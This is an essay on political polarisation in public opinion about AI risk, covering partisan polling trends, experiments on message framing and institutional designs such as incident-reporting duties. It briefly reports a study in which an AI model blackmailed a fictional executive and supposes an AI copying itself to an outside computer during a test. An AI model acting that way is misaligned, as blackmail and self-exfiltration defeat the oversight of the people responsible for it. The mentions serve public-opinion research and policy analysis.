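| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | +2 |
| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
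| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |

These questions differ too much to form a single trend, but the answers suggest that the parties were close until mid-2026 and then moved apart quickly. On the two most similar questions, both about speed, the gap between the parties was 5 points around the start of June and 22 points in late September. Different pollsters asked them, so some of the increase may come from differences in method.

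### Did the leaders move first?

Republican leaders changed position most clearly. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, his party followed him in doubting any regulation of AI, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier write in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI could drive 2026 midterm elections* (2025). That December, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that tried to regulate AI and to withhold funds from them (Sanders and Schneier, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, 2026). The same month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) called Republicans "the AI party", but noted that Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley were still warning about AI.

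Democratic leaders moved later and less decisively. In late 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sides with the Democrats, became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on new data centers. Most Democrats who were asked about the idea rejected it, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). By August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum wanted state-level pauses on data centers, but Democrats considering a run for president were avoiding Sanders's call to pause AI itself.

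The parties in Congress now differ sharply on AI. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* classed nearly 70% of Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats as generally critical. Fewer than 15% of either party's members took the opposite view.

Trump's return to office preceded the large gaps of September 2026. It also came before or during some of the fall in Republican concern that Pew measured, but Pew's surveys were two years apart, so the fall could have begun earlier. The effect of the presidency is clearer in people's trust in government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61% and 74%. The change of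 president explains this reversal, which nothing about the technology would.

Views of AI companies may have followed a similar course. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. The gap was only one point for Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration earlier that year by refusing to lift safeguards on its technology. Republicans' loyalty to Trump may have offset their greater warmth towards AI companies, though a good product could also appeal equally to both parties.

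The rise in liberals' fear of extinction is harder to attribute to Democratic leaders, because the party's likely presidential candidates were still avoiding the subject that summer. Liberals may have reacted against Trump's enthusiasm, much as Ma and Miles's respondents reacted against the other party's trade deal. They may also have reacted to events in September 2026, when industry figures issued a series of warnings and pollsters at Quinnipiac University noted public debate about rogue AI agents.

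Events alone don't explain why conservatives stayed at 44%. Trump opposed slowing AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The same warnings may have alarmed liberals while Trump's response reassured conservatives. But about six months after Republicans became "the AI party", their voters were still almost as likely as Democrats to think AI was advancing too quickly. If leaders divided the public, they probably did so mainly by influencing how people interpreted later warnings.

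### Agreement on policy, not on politicians

Most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The shares were similar in each party. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to competing with China and growing the economy, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm.

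Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found even broader support for safety rules. Of the adults it surveyed in September, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Majorities this large must include many supporters of both parties.

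Americans are much more divided over who should act. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey described in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet the parties were 65 points apart on whether Kamala Harris would have handled the issue better than Trump, close to the 75-point gap on immigration. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. A politician who made AI regulation a party cause might therefore divide people who currently agree that more regulation is needed.

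Trust in AI scientists was still only weakly tied to ideology in early 2025. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples to rate scientists on 13 qualities, such as trustworthiness and care to avoid unintended consequences. On a five-point scale, liberals rated AI scientists 0.48 points higher than conservatives did in 2024 and 0.28 points higher in 2025. The gap for climate scientists was 1.32 points in 2023. Ideology explained 31% of the variance in ratings of climate scientists, but only 2% for AI scientists in 2025.

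Liberals viewed AI scientists more warmly than conservatives did, even as they grew more worried about AI. A person can respect researchers and still fear what companies will do with their work. Walter and colleagues collected their last data in February 2025, at the start of Trump's second term, so their conclusion that AI had not become politicized may be out of date.

Beliefs about AI's economic effects could divide voters further. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein and four other political scientists, draws on a survey that asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whom AI would help or harm. The researchers sorted respondents into four types by their answers. A significant share saw AI as a threat that would hurt consumers and replace workers, and they preferred policies that delay job losses. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan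 battle over artificial intelligence* that more optimistic people preferred to help workers adapt, such as through retraining.

These beliefs already follow party lines, so a politician could win support by promising either to protect existing jobs or to prepare people for new ones. However, a single survey cannot show whether party shaped people's beliefs about AI or both came from something else, such as the kind of work they do. It also does not show how many voters would care enough to reward such a promise.

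### How the wording changes the answer

The number of Americans who fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is asked. In 2026, 27% of voters in Jain's poll called extinction from AI likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, and Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably be very concerned and still call it unlikely.

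The political divide may also depend on whether a poll question names AI. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. That 9-point gap is smaller than the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives over AI, but the two are not directly comparable because many Democrats are not liberal and many Republicans are not conservative.

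People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". In 2025, an Ipsos poll found Americans almost evenly split over whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found five times as many people concerned as excited. To explain the difference, Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* put the Ipsos question to 500 adults and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had in mind when they answered. Of those who had considered only AI's effects on individuals, 62% said the benefits were greater, compared with 31% of those who had also considered its effects on society.

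Second Raven attributes the difference entirely to what people had in mind. That influence may be smaller than it looks, because people who already dislike AI may be more likely to think about its effects on society. An experiment that randomly assigned what people considered would settle this.

The wording of a poll question can also widen a partisan gap. Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Eight in ten chose careful development, and Democrats and liberals were especially likely to. Republicans give more weight to competition with China, so mentioning it probably makes the parties look further apart than a question about risk alone would.

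### Outside the United States

If American party politics is behind the gap, left and right should be less divided in countries where parties have not taken sides. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Political ideology had no clear effect on whether people thought AI needed regulation, but people who saw AI as risky were more likely to want it regulated.

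That result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the analysis held perceived risk constant. If left-wing people wanted more regulation because they saw more risk, the difference would count as an effect of perceived risk rather than ideology. In a separate experiment, respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical rules, and people on the left and right had similar preferences about whether rules should favour safety or innovation. That comparison did not hold perceived risk constant, so it is better evidence that ideology matters little, though combining seven countries could hide a division in one of them.

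Worry is also growing in the United Kingdom, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, so American party politics is unlikely to be the only reason American liberals have become more alarmed. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents, and found that the two groups had systematically different beliefs about AI's effects on firms, consumers and workers. Voters there have therefore not simply adopted their local politicians' views.

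### More worried, or worried about different things?

YouGov's trend shows only that liberals' concern about catastrophic risk has risen relative to conservatives'. Whether the two groups now rank the dangers differently also depends on how concerned each group is about near-term harms.

The limited evidence suggests that partisans rank the dangers similarly. Travis M., writing for the research group Clearer Thinking, compared 16 concerns about AI and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. In the AP-NORC poll, top priorities for both parties included protecting jobs, which addresses a near-term harm, and human control of AI, which is central to preventing catastrophe. The parties differed most clearly on the environment and foreign competition, which have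 little to do with the split between AI ethics and AI safety.

AI skeptics on the right also combine the two kinds of concern. A spokeswoman for the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that favours caution, said in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the movement had "two big buckets" of concerns: acute harms and existential threats.

When polls make people choose, the public as a whole tends to worry less about AI acting on its own than about other harms. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. That question doesn't cleanly separate near-term harms from catastrophic risk, because a person could use AI to make a biological weapon, for example. In a closer comparison, from the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters leaned towards economic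 disruption as a greater worry than AI escaping human control.

The political trend does not match the split between researchers. Liberals' fear of extinction from AI rose by 19 points, even though many researchers in AI ethics, a field that shares the left's concern with inequality and discrimination, dismiss warnings of extinction. If liberal voters were taking their cue from these researchers, that fear should have fallen.

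## Which ways of communicating narrow the split

Campaigners and researchers have tested many messages about AI on the public, mostly to see which ones alarm people or move them to act. They have seldom checked whether a message also brings disagreeing groups closer together. A message that achieves one of these goals can work against another.

Suppose a pollster tries three messages about AI on equal numbers of teachers and engineers, and asks how concerned they are on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers in this table are invented.

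| | Teachers' concern | Engineers' concern | Average | Gap | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 10% |
| After a frightening message | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 10% |
| After a practical message | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 25% |
| After a reassuring message | 4.5 | 4 | 4.25 | 0.5 | 5% |

The frightening message raises concern the most but doubles the gap. The practical message, which might tell people whom to write to, gets people to sign without changing what anyone fears. The reassuring message nearly closes the gap by calming the teachers, but fewer people sign. That is a bad result if the danger is real, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement.

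A message that makes two groups equally worried about AI may not change how either group ranks the dangers. To test whether it narrows the split, researchers would have to measure how much more each group worries about near-term harms than about catastrophic risk (*n* − *c*), before and after the message. None of the studies below did this, so they can show at most whether a message narrows some other gap, such as the one between liberals and conservatives.

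### Facts with a congenial meaning

To overcome identity-protective cognition, Kahan and his colleagues recommend communicating through two channels at once. One carries the facts, and the other carries cues, such as the speaker, the pictures and the proposed solution, that people use to judge whether someone like them can accept those facts.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Everyone read the same article from an invented journal, which reported that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought and that the emissions limits then under discussion would not prevent disaster.

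Before the article, each person read one of three news stories. In one, scientists responded to the new findings by demanding stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for investment in geoengineering (large-scale technology to counteract climate change, such as reflectors that send sunlight back into space). The control group read about a town that made property developers pay for traffic lights.

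An earlier draft, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, sets out what rival theories predict. If people weigh evidence rationally, both climate stories should make the article more believable, because independent scientists in the stories accept its findings. If people look for ways to escape their fear, the promise of a technical solution should make them complacent. Kahan and his colleagues expected the effect to depend on values. Hierarchical individualists admire industry and technology, so they should resist a finding that seems to call for restrictions and be more open to one that seems to call for engineering.

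The results mostly fit this last prediction. People with opposing values disagreed less about whether the article was sound after reading about geoengineering than after reading about traffic lights. The geoengineering readers were also slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, so the prospect of a technical solution did not make them complacent. But the effect was small, and Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, points out that the margins of error overlap considerably. He also notes that the story about stricter limits increased polarization.

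Skuce mainly objects that the geoengineering story was misleading because it presented geoengineering as a way to spare consumers and businesses the heavy cost of cutting emissions. The US National Academy of Sciences had estimated that capturing carbon dioxide from the air would cost $400 to $1,000 a tonne, much more than most ways of cutting emissions. Real geoengineering would probably also need taxes and international agreements, which hierarchical individualists tend to dislike. One reader of Skuce's article replied that an invented solution was a fair way to test whether people doubt a problem because they dislike the usual remedy. That is a defence of using one in a psychology experiment, but a public campaign has to describe remedies that exist.

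This experiment did measure the gap between groups, but on climate change. If the result carries over to AI, a warning about catastrophe should divide people less when it comes with a remedy they like. Individualists might take the warning more seriously if it came with a call for better safety technology rather than a new licensing agency. AI ethics researchers might take it more seriously if it came with a demand for independent audits of AI companies rather than a request to trust them.

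However, regulation may be less divisive for AI than for climate change, which would leave less disagreement for a congenial remedy to reduce. In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither ideology nor trust in government had a clear effect on whether people wanted AI regulated.

### Matching the argument to the audience's morals

Another approach, moral reframing, keeps the proposal the same but argues for it in terms of the audience's moral values. Psychologists have found that conservatives tend to rely more than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, while liberals emphasise fairness and care. For example, conservatives are more likely to support universal health insurance when told that it will reduce the number of infected people than when told that everyone deserves to be healthy.

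Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, tried this approach on AI. In their first survey, of 400 Americans, conservatives were less comfortable than liberals with letting AI diagnose diseases or drive cars. The difference largely disappeared after controlling for how risky people thought these uses were. In a second survey, covering 27 tasks, conservatives trusted AI less with serious jobs such as flying a plane, but not with trivial ones such as recommending music. These relationships were weak. Even models that included age, gender and other characteristics explained only about 5% to 10% of the differences between people.

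Castelo and Ward then gave another 400 Americans one of two arguments for using AI in healthcare. The fairness argument was that AI would give people more equal access to good care, and the purity argument was that it would reduce the number of diseased and infected people. The table shows average support for AI in healthcare after reading the argument.

| | Fairness argument | Purity argument |
|---|---|---|
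| Liberals | 7.90 | 7.07 |
| Conservatives | 6.51 | 6.76 |
| Gap | 1.39 | 0.31 |

The purity argument narrowed the gap a lot, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from liberals, who found it less persuasive than the fairness argument. The difference among conservatives could easily be due to chance. The comparison included only about 54 conservatives, so it could have missed a modest effect.

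A follow-up experiment with 200 conservatives also found no advantage for a conservative argument, even though this version appealed to tradition and patriotism as well as purity. Average support was 6.23 after reading it and 6.26 after reading an argument about fairness and care. Castelo and Ward suggest that conservative arguments might work better coming from a trusted conservative than from university researchers in an online survey. The HPV experiment supports this, because the gap there depended on who made each argument.

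These results concern acceptance of a useful AI application rather than fear of a danger. They are also dated, because conservatives were warier of AI than liberals in 2021, but by September 2026 liberals were warier. An argument that made conservatives more comfortable with AI would now probably widen the political gap.

### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Some campaigners want to stop talking to the public about extinction and talk about familiar harms instead. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) defend this approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, arguing that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

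They did test the messages themselves, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The test used 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the best and worst in each. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

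On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it was fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal overall but did better with Trump voters and the oldest participants. Such weapons could also cause a catastrophe, so people may be put off by talk of extinction rather than by catastrophic risk in general.

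The method can only rank the messages against one another. The study had no control group, so the extinction messages could have come last and still been better than no message. Participants also only said what would move them, and nobody counted actual signatures. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme well. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average score was zero, meaning people chose its remaining messages as best and worst about equally often.

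Trippenbach and Scala are advocates. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public over AI risks, and their paper argues for a popular movement. They take extinction seriously, so they might have preferred messages about it to do well. But the foundation had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a five-country survey that June, and the new results support that strategy.

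Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether any message brought groups closer together. A message with broad appeal may avoid widening a gap without narrowing it. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a message can raise concern and still be a poor way to get people to sign a petition.

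The strategy could still affect the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety. Its supporters hope that anger over present harms, such as chatbots that endanger vulnerable teenagers, will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could also help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that politicians might stop at something smaller, such as age limits for chatbots. People in AI ethics might welcome the new allies, or resent the use of present harms as a means to another end.

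### An evening at Harvard and eight pages of warnings

Other researchers have measured what happens when people spend more time on the argument for catastrophic risk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. The physics teacher Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Afterward, the audience asked questions.

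In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

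The event had very different effects on newcomers and experts. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the arguments.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

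Before the event, people's estimates were not significantly related to how familiar they were with the arguments. Afterwards, people who had been less familiar with them tended to give higher estimates. If every group had started at the same average, the changes in their estimates would have put newcomers 16 points above experts. The event therefore raised concern overall but also opened a gap. The evidence about experts is weak, because only two of them changed their answers, but the contrast between newcomers and people who already knew a great deal is based on larger numbers.

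Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make better use of the counterarguments. A simpler explanation is that people who knew the arguments had already taken them into account. The newcomers may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The audience was far from typical, since people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. Kestin and Soares did not report results by political party, so the event can't show whether such talks would bring liberals and conservatives closer.

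Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested written warnings on a more ordinary audience, Americans without a background in computer science. They gave each participant a packet of seven or eight pages. The "Doomsday" packet contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, an article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a report on an experiment in which an AI model blackmailed a fictional executive. The analysis included 97 people who read this packet and passed a comprehension test.

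After people read warnings about AI catastrophe, their average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale. Their confidence that testing could make AI safe fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Their expectations about AI replacing human workers, a common near-term worry, hardly changed.

The result for loss of control is harder to interpret. Among people who read the warnings, agreement with statements about it fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07, which the researchers considered inconclusive. But they had used different statements before and after. The early ones were easy to accept, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while one of the later ones was that humans might be unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell more, by 0.29 to 0.75 points, among people who answered the same questions but read neutral descriptions of AI. Compared with them, readers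 of the warnings may have become more worried about losing control.

Hou and colleagues recorded participants' political identity but did not report results by party. If the readers of the Doomsday packet resembled the whole sample, they included about 42 people on the Democratic side and 25 on the Republican side, too few to detect a modest change in the gap.

In AI ethics, Emily Bender and others object to words that make AI sound human, such as "hallucination", because they could mislead people about what the technology can do. In the main part of the same study, researchers gave 718 other participants neutral descriptions of AI, some with human-like language and some without. The wording had little or no immediate effect on opinions, including on loss of control. Safety advocates could therefore adopt plainer language as a courtesy to their critics without weakening their message, but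 doing so is unlikely to calm the public. Years of exposure to human-like language could still have effects that don't appear after one reading session.

### Meeting someone who breaks the pattern

People may also overestimate how much they disagree. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their view. They then discussed it with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to play a supporter of their own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with them.

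A Democrat expects other Democrats to agree and Republicans to disagree, so of the four combinations, the surprising ones were an opponent who agreed and an ally who disagreed. The researchers measured hostility by asking people to rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100, then subtracting the other party's rating from their own party's. The difference averaged 47.5 points at the start. Compared with people who met an ally who agreed, it fell by 5.3 points among those who met an opponent who agreed, and by 3.1 points among those who met an ally who disagreed.

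Encountering an opponent who agreed with them made people feel warmer towards the other party, while encountering an ally who disagreed mainly made them feel colder towards their own. The second effect also narrows the gap, but in a less desirable way, much as Castelo and Ward's purity argument did by putting off liberals. Both encounters made people think the parties were closer on the issue, by 9.6 points for the agreeing opponent and 4.6 for the disagreeing ally.

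The conversations did not noticeably change participants' own positions. When 1,627 participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had gone. The only one that clearly remained was that people who had talked to a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as further from their views. Participants also enjoyed the surprising conversations less than talking to an ally who agreed with them, so few people would be likely to seek out such conversations.

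The study measured gaps in feeling and in perceived opinion on general political issues that participants chose. One advantage of applying the method to AI is that the surprising agreement is real. A campaign could truthfully tell each side that most of the other side also thinks AI is developing too fast. That might soften their disagreement over whom to trust with regulation, but the campaign would probably need to repeat the message often.

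Researchers might respond to similar surprises, such as an AI safety researcher campaigning against biased hiring software or an ethicist taking extinction seriously. The existential-risk researcher Haydn Belfield did something like this when he signed the FAccT statement. Nobody seems to have measured whether such gestures change what either community thinks of the other.

### An appetite for surprise

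Some people may be more open than others to evidence that contradicts their side. The Cultural Cognition Project studied this using a science curiosity scale it had developed for research on science documentaries, which predicts how engaged viewers will be. The researchers compared how science curiosity and science comprehension related to people's views of disputed risks, including climate change, fracking and gun ownership.

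Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans who understood science better disagreed more about risks. Those who were more curious about science were more worried about some risks and less worried about others than less curious members of their own side, and these differences went in the same direction on both sides. Kahan suggests this is because curious people enjoy discovering they were wrong, which is the opposite of defending what their group believes. He also called the data "pretty baffling" and said he had not expected them.

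People can move in the same direction without getting closer. If curious liberals and curious conservatives are each one point more worried than the less curious people on their own side, the gap between liberals and conservatives is the same size in both groups. The data are also correlational, and none of the risks involved AI. Even if curiosity does help, it is a personal trait, and a campaigner would first have to find a message that evokes it.

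## Which institutions bring the two concerns together

Unlike a message, which can narrow a disagreement only by changing someone's mind, an institution can also get people to act together while they still disagree. Reformers have proposed several such institutions for AI, each addressing a different cause of the split. Among these, researchers have measured effects on disagreement only for mini-publics, which are randomly selected groups of citizens who study an issue, deliberate and report their views. That evidence comes mainly from subjects other than AI.

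| Design | Cause of the split it acts on | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy solutions | Rival worldviews | Case studies, mainly of environmental policy |
| Incompletely theorized agreement | Different forecasts and values | Historical parallels; still a proposal for most AI policy |
| Coalitions on one demand | Party politics and mistrust | Real coalitions, but no measured effect on the split |
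| Official bodies that cover both concerns | Competition for attention | Real bodies, but no measured effect on the split |
| Shared research problems and venues | Separate research communities | Measured overlap in topics; most remedies are proposals |
| Mini-publics | Group identity and party politics | Measured effects on policy disagreements |

### Clumsy solutions

Grid-group theorists expect that people with different worldviews will never agree on what the problem is. Thompson and Verweij (2004), in *The Case for Clumsiness*, conclude that a good policy should combine the rival answers instead of choosing one. They call such a policy clumsy, a term they borrow from the law professor Michael Shapiro. Under a clumsy policy, everyone gets a hearing and the others have to respond, while an elegant policy serves one definition of the problem and shuts out people who define it differently.

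The argument for clumsiness is that each way of organising fails on its own. Egalitarian groups have no accepted way to settle disputes, so they may stall or expel dissenters. Hierarchies tend to become corrupt and narrow-minded unless outsiders demand openness. Markets need someone to enforce contracts and to stop the winners from shutting out newcomers.

Thompson and Verweij's main example is climate change. Egalitarians blame overconsumption in rich countries, hierarchists blame a lack of global planning, and individualists think the alarm is exaggerated and trust inventors to deal with whatever happens. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions, reflected almost only the hierarchists' view. In June 2004, Thompson and Verweij wrote that the treaty had collapsed because Russia would not ratify it. Russia ratified it later that year, and it took effect in February 2005.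 Their example still carries some weight because the United States never joined, but it is weak evidence that the theory can predict which policies will fail.

The later Paris Agreement suits cultural theorists better. *Cultural Theory's contributions to climate science* (Verweij, Ney and Thompson, 2022) points out that it resembles the treaty they had long recommended, with ambitious global goals and voluntary national commitments, but does not claim that the theory caused it. The paper also lists organisations that use the idea of clumsy solutions, including the US Environmental Protection Agency, which uses it to structure public participation. This shows that officials find the idea helpful, but not that it reduces disagreement. *I disagree, therefore I am* (Verweij, Van Egmond and colleagues, 2014) acknowledged that the evidence for resolving social problems in this way was mostly qualitative.

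People with different worldviews prefer different ways of making a policy clumsy. Egalitarians want everyone affected to deliberate as equals until they agree. Hierarchists want experts to listen to the public and then assemble a solution from the best arguments. Individualists want rules that force rivals to answer each other's criticisms, so that a solution emerges without consensus. Thompson and Verweij recommend mixing the three.

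Clumsy solutions, which offer something to people with every worldview, would directly address the split over AI only if rival worldviews help to cause it, and nobody has properly tested whether they do. This approach might still help keep an AI law in force, because a law designed this way has fewer determined opponents.

### Agreement without shared reasons

In an incompletely theorized agreement, people back the same measure for different reasons and leave the argument about those reasons unsettled. Stix and Maas (2021) apply this idea from constitutional law to AI in *Bridging the Gap*. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They note that an agreement of this kind made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

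The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their views after eight weeks of argument, so at least some of the disagreement about AI seems to meet the first condition. Stix and Maas admit that people also disagree about whether the problem is too urgent to wait.

They suggest four areas where the two communities could agree on policy: rules for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and protection from systems that secretly steer people's behaviour. In the last area, people who worry about near-term harms want to stop companies and governments from manipulating the public. People who worry about the distant future fear that one generation could use such systems to make its own values permanent. Both groups have reason to support privacy and transparency rules.

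Stix and Maas use historical cases to argue that a united field achieves more. In 2003, a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left the field with a crude public image, and its members missed a chance to promote responsible development together. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and built links with officials and Soviet colleagues. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting these missiles. But a few chosen cases cannot show that unity explains the different outcomes, and the two governments may have had their own reasons to limit the missiles.

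The proposal dates from January 2021, when Stix and Maas warned that public quarrels could lead policymakers to treat AI researchers as a collection of interest groups. The dispute over the pause letter came two years later.

They also list ways such an agreement can go wrong. It may break down without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. And people may agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible, which commits nobody to anything and makes it harder to discuss the remaining differences.

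### Testing a duty to report incidents

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious AI incidents to a public agency. Its definition of a serious incident includes deaths, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The table shows how people with each worldview, and researchers in each community, might respond. The entries follow from grid-group theory and the communities' known concerns, not from a survey.

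| Who | Reason to support the duty | Likely objection | Change that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchists | Officials need records to set proper limits | Unreliable reports | Standard forms and trained investigators |
| Egalitarians | Companies could no longer hide harm | Officials may protect companies | Public reports, and a right for victims to file them |
| Individualists | Buyers and insurers could avoid bad products | Cost to small firms | A short form and a high threshold |
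| Fatalists | Little, since nothing will change | Nobody will read the reports | A reply to every victim who files one |
| AI ethics | Proof of harms that companies deny | The law may count only disasters | Patterns of unfair decisions count as incidents |
| AI safety | Early warning that control is slipping | The first catastrophe may be the last | Near misses and alarming test results count |

A law that contains only the bare duty is an incompletely theorized agreement, because everyone can support the same sentence for their own reasons. Adding the changes from the last column brings it closer to a clumsy solution, because each group has then shaped the law.

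Some of the changes conflict. A high reporting threshold would spare small firms but exclude near misses. Publishing every report would reassure egalitarians, but a report on how someone got a model to help design a weapon could teach others to do the same. Legislators could exempt small firms from reporting near misses. They could also let the agency remove dangerous details before publication, though egalitarians would then have to trust officials to decide which details are dangerous.

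Both communities might vote for a duty to report "serious incidents" and then find that its wording left out the case they cared about most. Stix and Maas warn against this kind of vague agreement. In the Dutch benefits scandal, no single family's tax demand looked like a national disaster, so a law that covered only individual events could have missed it. A law that covered only actual harm would miss a case where an AI system copied itself to an outside computer during a test and engineers deleted the copy within minutes, before anyone was hurt.

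Research papers give a hint of who would support public oversight, which includes auditing and incident reporting. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to identify themes in the few papers that discuss the other field closely or combine ideas from both. Public oversight came up in 13 of the 38 AI safety papers that tried to bridge the fields, but in only one of the 21 AI ethics papers that did so. It also came up in seven of the 26 ethics papers that tried to discredit AI safety. The ethicists most interested in enforceable oversight may therefore be among those least willing to work with safety researchers. The numbers are small, and nobody checked the model's themes against independent human judgement.

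### Coalitions on one demand

A coalition can avoid many of these difficulties by asking for only one thing. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

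The two conditions appeal to different people, who can sign without agreeing about religion, markets or Trump. Someone who fears extinction can sign because of the scientific condition, while someone who objects to a few companies deciding humanity's future can sign because of the public one.

The coalition is politically broad, but its demand still concerns advanced AI. An AI ethics researcher who regards superintelligence as a marketing term has little reason to sign, and may feel that signing would lend the idea credibility. Such a statement can keep concern about catastrophe from becoming tied to one party without resolving the dispute among researchers. The list of names also shows only who agreed, not whether signing changed what the signatories think of one another.

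The campaign to regulate military AI has had more success in bringing the two concerns together. Stix and Maas describe years of joint work by activists and lawyers, some motivated by near-term harms and others by long-term risks. The subject may help, because a weapon that chooses its own targets can kill the wrong person today and also gives a machine the kind of power that AI safety researchers want to keep in human hands. Most people can object to such a weapon without first accepting a disputed forecast.

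### Official bodies with wide and narrow remits

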